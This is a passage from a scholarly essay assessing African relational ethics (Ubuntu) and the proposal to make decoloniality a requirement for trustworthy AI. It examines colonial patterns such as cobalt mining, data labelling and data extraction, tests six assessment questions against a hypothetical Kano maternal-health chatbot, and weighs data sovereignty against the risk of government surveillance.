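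Burbidge (2019), in *Trust and social relations in African politics*, calls Africa "a place of low social trust". This means that Eke and colleagues' description of African life is partly an ideal, though it doesn't refute an ethic that values trust. They themselves write that colonial rule eroded trust within communities. A ministry that introduces an AI system can't assume it will receive the trust that people give their relatives.

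### The dispute over Ubuntu

Critics often object that such appeals to African values treat a continent as one culture. Eke and his co-authors deny that Africa is monolithic, but this only partly answers the objection because they still assert shared values. In his foreword to the 2023 book, Mark Coeckelbergh warns that "African ethics is not one thing". The table of words for trust illustrates the difficulty, with four of its nine entries Nigerian, counting the Hausa *dogara*, and none in Arabic, Berber or Amharic. Eke could fairly reply that Europeans also disagree about dignity and still write it into common guidelines, but Europeans had institutions in which to negotiate the wording. Africans could reasonably start a similar negotiation from shared values, but they would still need to negotiate.

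In *The end of ubuntu*, the philosophers Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013) pose a deeper challenge, arguing that Ubuntu is outdated. They argue that the new black elite in South Africa has promoted it as a project of identity, and that similar projects elsewhere on the continent failed. They also think Ubuntu depends on small, close-knit communities that industrial society has largely destroyed. In those communities, neighbours could help with each other's harvests, and elders could talk until they agreed. Matolino and Kwindingwi fear that without such communities, Ubuntu becomes a tool for politicians.

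Metz concedes that calls to return to a harmonious pre-colonial past do harm, but he denies that misuse refutes a theory. Some people have used evolution to argue against helping the poor, yet biologists have not abandoned it. He adds that people in Johannesburg can still be compassionate and share what they have, and that Ubuntu always included hospitality to strangers. He also argues that Ubuntu can justify impersonal bureaucratic rules. An official who applies the same rules to everyone shows little togetherness, but a state that helped people according to how well they got on with its officials would treat its citizens worse. Matolino maintained that Metz's reply left the original argument intact.

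The example is relevant to AI because governments use automated systems for this kind of work, such as deciding who receives a benefit. On Metz's account, a consistent system that serves people's needs could satisfy Ubuntu even though no one at the ministry knows the applicants. But fairness and reliability are already European requirements. Oyowe objects that Metz's theory moves towards liberalism, and the more easily Ubuntu fits a modern state, the less it adds to the guidelines Eke wants to correct.

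Metz at least shows that Ubuntu need not be vague. Eke and his co-authors adopt neither Metz's principle nor a rival one, and in the closing chapter they say they are not proposing "a fully formed framework". Metz's point about misuse also supports their recommendation of an ideal more than their description of African societies. Matolino notes in *Ubuntu and Violence* that violence has been central to public life in the countries that gave Ubuntu its name.

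The harmony test is the most worrying part of the proposal for people at odds with their neighbours. In a town hostile to gay people, most residents might see an app that helps gay men discreetly find an HIV clinic as a threat to harmony. A wife may want to keep a test result from her husband's relatives, and in an umunna, where descent runs through men, she may have little say in what the group decides. A unanimous village meeting is weak evidence that everyone agreed, because communal values and people's sense of their own low status can stop them from voicing concerns, as Amugongo and colleagues warn in their survey paper.

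Defenders of relational ethics reply that silence under pressure is not harmony, because it lacks the mutual care that harmony requires. In their 2026 paper, Amugongo and colleagues replace respect for autonomy with "respect for persons", which covers both communal ties and individual choices. One person in the 2025 survey described trust as being able to hold a different opinion from the rest of the company. Eke and his co-authors also keep the European requirement of non-discrimination, which would protect the app's users if it outranked the harmony test, but they don't say whether it does. A safer rule would let a community refuse data collection, but would never let it hand over the data of a member who has refused or block a service because the majority disapproves of the people who need it.

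## Decoloniality as a requirement for trustworthy AI

A community's right to refuse data collection is part of a larger demand made by Wakunuma, Ogoh, Akintoye and Eke (2025). In *Decoloniality as an Essential Trustworthy AI Requirement*, they argue that AI developers must rid their systems of colonial patterns before Africans have reason to trust them. A system that retains these patterns, they write, "will not and should not be considered trustworthy for any context in Africa".

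The sentence combines a prediction with a moral claim. The prediction is doubtful, because millions of Africans already use foreign-built chatbots and translation tools, and presumably some of them trust the results. The argument for the moral claim is that what people may reasonably expect of a system depends on their society and its history, and many African societies still live with the effects of colonial rule.

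Events in Kano, in northern Nigeria, support the point about history. In 1996 the American drug company Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children there during a meningitis epidemic, and parents later said that nobody had told them it was an experiment. In 2003 the state government suspended polio vaccination after religious leaders claimed that the vaccine caused infertility. The claim was false, but the Pfizer trial had given people in Kano a reason to be wary of foreign medicine that people in Leicester did not have.

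### The Nottingham workshop

Many of the chapter's ideas had come up at the workshop that Eke and Reyes Cruz held at the University of Nottingham on 9 May 2024. Patrice Haynes opened it with a lecture that drew examples from education and cultural heritage. In these, people acknowledged colonial legacies and added views from outside Europe. They did not necessarily try to remove the legacies, and removal may be neither possible nor wanted. Two groups then discussed what decolonising AI means, why anyone should do it and how.

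Participants described decoloniality as recognising imperialist ideals and the dismissal of non-Western values in the way people make and use AI. Some thought developers should build all of a society's relevant values into the systems meant for it. Others wanted to end the exploitation of people and the environment, and to secure ownership of data, natural resources and algorithms from the Global South. Their reasons included distributing benefits more fairly and preventing the Global North from controlling the story told about AI. Both groups wanted policymakers, companies, academics and citizens from North and South to put decoloniality into practice by working together on requirements, ways of checking them and a training toolkit.

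Eke and Reyes Cruz describe the aim as a "fair pluriversal approach". This aim is hard to reconcile with building all of a society's values into AI, since people in one city may disagree about contraception or who should see a patient's records. The report lists eight participants but not how many held each view. It is a useful record of where the 2025 proposal came from, but weak evidence of what Africans want.

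### Six colonial patterns

Wakunuma and colleagues say there is "sufficient evidence" that AI systems often perpetuate colonial forms of domination. They cite a philosophical essay and, according to their reference list, a study of thyroid nodules in children. The second citation is presumably a mix-up between two researchers named Arora. The paper has better evidence for some of the six patterns it goes on to describe.

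The comparison with colonial rule is strongest for mining. They cite research on child labour and unsafe conditions in cobalt mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo, including a 2011 report on small-scale mines in Katanga. Under Belgian rule, the company Union Minière mined copper and cobalt in the same region for European industry. The connection with AI is weaker, since most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, and the 2011 report predates the boom in AI hardware. The Congolese state now grants the mining licences, and Chinese companies run many of the big mines, so "Global North" is a poor description of the buyers and owners.

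Data labelling is also a fairly strong comparison. They cite press reports about Kenyan workers harmed by screening disturbing material for AI models, and a study of French companies that outsource labelling to Madagascar, a former French colony. But colonial governments often forced people to work, whereas labellers apply for these jobs and can leave, so the charge of exploitation has to rest on low pay, psychological harm and weak legal protection.

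How closely data extraction resembles colonial extraction depends on the case. Unlike a colonial company that took land from its owners, a company that copies a clinic's records leaves the clinic with the originals, though the clinic loses control of the data and a share of the profit. If the company then sells the clinic a diagnostic tool built from those records, the trade resembles exporting raw cotton and importing finished cloth. On the lack of proper consent, Wakunuma and colleagues cite work on China's role in African AI and give no figures.

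A common objection to the term "data colonialism" is that colonial rule involved physical violence and data collection does not. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, replies that police and armies use AI to identify, locate and imprison people. This reply works for surveillance but not for an advertising company's records of what people click on. And in Africa, the government doing the surveillance is usually African.

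AI research is concentrated in the United States, Europe and China, although Wakunuma and colleagues cite no figures for that either. They compare this concentration with colonial economies in which unfair rules stopped colonies from developing their own industries, and they blame strict intellectual property law today. Developers can now download and adapt many capable models, which weakens the complaint about intellectual property but doesn't change who owns the chips and data centres.

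Of the problems described as colonial, unrepresentative data fits the label least well. Face-recognition software makes more errors on darker skin, but a model can also work poorly for rural Finns because its training data includes too few of them. To call a gap in the data colonial, one would have to trace it to colonial rule or its after-effects, for instance through the lack of funding for African research.

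For imported ethics, they cite their own earlier work. The philosopher Uchenna Okeja, whom Mollema quotes, calls colonisation a "conceptual adjustment program" that replaced customary rule with written law and polygamy with monogamy. Colonial officials had soldiers to enforce those changes, whereas a ministry that copies a European guideline may be under commercial pressure but can still decline.

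*Colonial structures in AI* (2026), a review of Latin American decolonial literature, similarly concludes that Eurocentric and capitalist thinking shapes AI. This is not quite independent support, because both literatures draw on Quijano. The review focuses on how colonial structures persist, whereas Wakunuma and colleagues try to say what developers should do about them.

### How the requirement would work

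They propose five criteria:

- representation and inclusion, meaning how representative the datasets and the development team are
- meaningful involvement of local communities
- cultural sensitivity, including language, values and local needs
- the effect on the local economy and on people's social position
- data sovereignty, meaning who owns or controls data collected in Africa

Under the European guidelines, developers should already avoid unfair bias and consult the people affected. A decoloniality requirement mainly adds ownership and the distribution of money.

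An assessor could choose from several methods. Ethical and social impact assessments are meant to identify potential harm, ideally before a system goes into use. The company or an outside body could audit the system, and diversity metrics could track who appears in the datasets and who works on the team. Surveys, interviews and public consultations would show what the community thinks. Wakunuma and colleagues also suggest standards and certification for "decolonial AI", but they don't say who would issue a certificate or what should happen to a system that fails.

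Certification may not suit the kind of trust they want. Amugongo and colleagues point out that checklists and certification schemes are built on particular ideas of trust. A certificate reassures a hospital manager who trusts the body that issued it, but it means less to a patient who trusts the nurse she has known for ten years.

The chapter also lists six questions for developers in a table, which are easiest to judge with a specific product in mind. Suppose a British company sells clinics in Kano a chatbot that advises pregnant women. It answers in English and Hausa and runs on an American general-purpose model. Contractors in Nairobi rated its practice answers, and the company stores the women's messages on a server in Ireland.

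| Question | What an assessor could check | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developers consider local languages, beliefs and cultural values? | Accuracy in Hausa and in English | Which of Nigeria's several hundred languages are "relevant", and what to do when a belief conflicts with medical advice |
| Did they consider using local data, and do local people or institutions own and control the datasets? | The contract, the training records the company holds and the location of the server | How much data must be local, and whether the patient, the clinic or the state should own it |
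| Did they use local experts or, if there were none, help to train some? | Staff lists and training records | Whether one Nigerian midwife is enough |
| If they mine local resources, do they share the benefits fairly? | Nothing, since the company does no mining | What a fair share is, and whether the question covers suppliers |
| Did the community have a voice throughout? | Minutes of meetings and changes made afterwards | Who speaks for the women, and whether they could have stopped the project |
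| Do local experts and workers receive fair pay? | Contracts and payslips | Whether "fair" means the minimum wage, a living wage or British rates |

An assessor could find evidence on five of the six questions, but none of the six has a pass mark. The first two mostly ask whether the developers "considered" something, so a company could answer yes after one meeting. The mining question exempts nearly every software company, although the cobalt in its suppliers' hardware was one of the reasons for the requirement. The pay question covers "local" workers but doesn't make clear whether they include the contractors in Nairobi. There is also no rule for combining the answers if the chatbot does well on language and badly on ownership.

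Beliefs raise a harder problem. A good chatbot would know that many of its users fast during Ramadan, and would explain the risks of fasting during pregnancy and the religious exemption. If a user repeats the old rumour about the polio vaccine, the chatbot should correct her politely. Both answers require knowledge of Kano, but only the first fits easily under respect for local beliefs. The six questions don't cover whether the medical advice is right, so the older requirement of technical robustness is still needed.

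The questions would be more useful in a purchasing contract than on a certificate. Kano's health ministry could require that Hausa answers be as accurate as English ones, that clinics control the messages and that the Nairobi contractors earn a stated wage. Another state could set different terms, which would fit the pluriversal aim better than one standard for the whole continent.

### What the four authors concede

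Wakunuma and colleagues admit that diversity metrics could become a box-ticking exercise, but think they would still help. They also acknowledge that Africa depends on large technology companies, which supply everything from processors to cloud storage and increasingly pay for discussions of African regulation. This dependence makes it hard to take the word "essential" literally. If relying on American chips or clouds disqualifies a system, almost no system passes, and most of the African products that Eke and his co-authors praised in 2023 probably fail. If some dependence is acceptable, the requirement is a matter of degree, and someone has to specify the limit.

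They also concede that people interpret decoloniality in various ways, which makes it difficult to set goals or measure progress, and they present their chapter as an attempt to address this problem. There is no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" means either, according to *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which grew out of a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University. Worked examples would help more than another definition. As of December 2026, though, no regulator or company appears to have adopted the requirement, and there seem to be no published trials or criticisms of the six questions.

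### Who should control the data

Under the proposal, a country or community would store, process and own the data collected there. It is possible to do one of these without the others. Amazon and Microsoft both have data centres in South Africa, so a hospital can keep its records in Africa while an American company runs the machines. United States law can also oblige American companies to hand over data they control, even data held abroad.

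Moving control to the national government creates a different danger. Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma warn that governments with poor human rights records could misuse AI surveillance. Uganda, for example, reportedly bought Huawei technology to spy on opponents. Elsewhere in the 2023 book, Okolo, Aruleba and Obaido write that many African states already monitor citizens with AI surveillance systems, mostly run by foreign organisations, and that governments often shut down the internet to silence people. A government that owned the country's health and phone data would need less foreign help to monitor its citizens.

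The best reply is that data sovereignty need not mean state ownership. Wakunuma and colleagues speak of "citizens and local institutions", which could include a clinic, a farmers' cooperative or a university. The Ugandan case also suggests that foreign ownership does not in itself protect people, since the supplier was foreign. But elsewhere in the chapter they speak of nations controlling data, and they do not say who prevails when a citizen and her government disagree. The requirement would be safer with a rule that officials need a court order to see personal records, wherever the records are stored.

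Local owners can also treat people badly. Okolo and colleagues doubt that African financial technology start-ups, which promise better access to finance, improve the lives of the poorest. A Lagos lender that sells its customers' phone records could meet a requirement for local ownership but would fail the European requirement on privacy, which is a good reason to keep both requirements.

Strict localisation also hinders researchers. A team studying a rare disease may need records from ten countries, and Eke's own work on neuroscience data aimed to make such sharing possible. Okolo and colleagues describe a compromise in the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in poorer countries. The people who create a dataset own it, but researchers everywhere can use it. This arrangement suits crop photographs and recordings of spoken Hausa better than medical records, and lets large companies use the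 data without paying.

### Adding to the list or rejecting it

Wakunuma and colleagues accept the existing requirements and add one. Mollema's argument suggests that this is too modest. Mollema takes the idea of "disenclosure" from the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe, for whom decolonisation means taking down the barriers that colonial rule put up in land, body and mind. Applied to AI, it has three parts:

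- politically, to stop AI from strengthening digital capitalism
- ecologically, to repair the damage done by mining and data centres
- epistemically, to stop developers from presenting Western knowledge and values as universal

Mollema holds that decolonising AI has limited value unless it is revolutionary, and dismisses bias correction as a "band-aid". Companies and governments can absorb milder reforms, for example by inviting marginalised people to a design workshop, calling the result participatory and leaving ownership and mining unchanged. On this view, a certificate for "decolonial AI" would be well suited to ethics washing, the use of ethical language to avoid real change. Somewhat awkwardly, Mollema's is the philosophical essay that Wakunuma and colleagues cite as evidence of colonial patterns.

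The two proposals also differ in that data sovereignty puts a barrier around a country's data, while disenclosure removes barriers. They may be compatible, since Mollema objects to barriers that oppress people, and a barrier can also protect a weaker party. That argument is harder to make for a national data store that the police can search.

Mollema offers very little to a buyer in Kano and leaves the practical work to others. But Mollema comes close to providing a way to assess a system by arguing that its decolonial capacity depends on who made it, where and from what resources, and on the safeguards where people use it. Wakunuma and colleagues ask similar questions.

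Nkwo and Adamu (2024), in *AI "Ethics Shopping" and "Governance Shrinking" in Africa*, are suspicious of lists for another reason. They borrow the term "ethics shopping" from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who uses it for organisations that pick the principles that justify what they already do. A longer list gives such organisations more principles to pick from. "Governance shrinking" is Nkwo and Adamu's version of Floridi's "ethics shirking", in which organisations do less ethical work where rules are weak and people are poor. They argue that African governments copy Western frameworks to show that they are willing to act, and Effoduh (2026) makes the same charge in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*. Calling decoloniality "essential" would prevent ethics shopping only if a regulator enforced the requirement, and Wakunuma and colleagues do ask governments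 to write it into law.

Nkwo and Adamu themselves propose that governance start from the grass roots, with the nationalisation of data as the first step. That step conflicts with a grass-roots approach because it would give the data to the same governments they accuse of imitation, and they propose no check on what officials do with it.

Plans like these are open to the charge of anti-Western nationalism. Wakunuma and colleagues reply that they do not deny the validity of Northern knowledge, and they quote the sociologist Ramón Grosfoguel, who criticises "both Eurocentric and Third World fundamentalisms" because each recognises only one tradition as the source of truth. Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, takes a similar position with "Two-Eyed Seeing", an Indigenous approach that joins Indigenous and Western ways of knowing. Wakunuma and colleagues' reply is good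 on knowledge but weaker on data, because a rule that keeps data in the country is a nationalist policy even if the people who wrote it accept Northern knowledge. But Grosfoguel criticises nationalism too, and a Ugandan dissident could quote the same passage against a government that invoked data sovereignty to justify spying on her.

The requirement does challenge existing lists in one respect, because most of the European requirements concern a system and its use, while several of the colonial patterns concern an industry. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026) reports that speakers at the 2026 Africa Just AI conference criticised global frameworks in general for ignoring inequalities along the whole chain of production, from data harvesting to content moderation. A product assessment can deal with language, consultation and control of records, but it can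 do little about who owns the world's data centres, just as a fair trade label can raise the price a coffee farmer receives without changing who owns the roasting companies. Labour law and trade policy are better tools for addressing labellers' pay and the terms of mining licences, because they also bind companies that never apply for a certificate.
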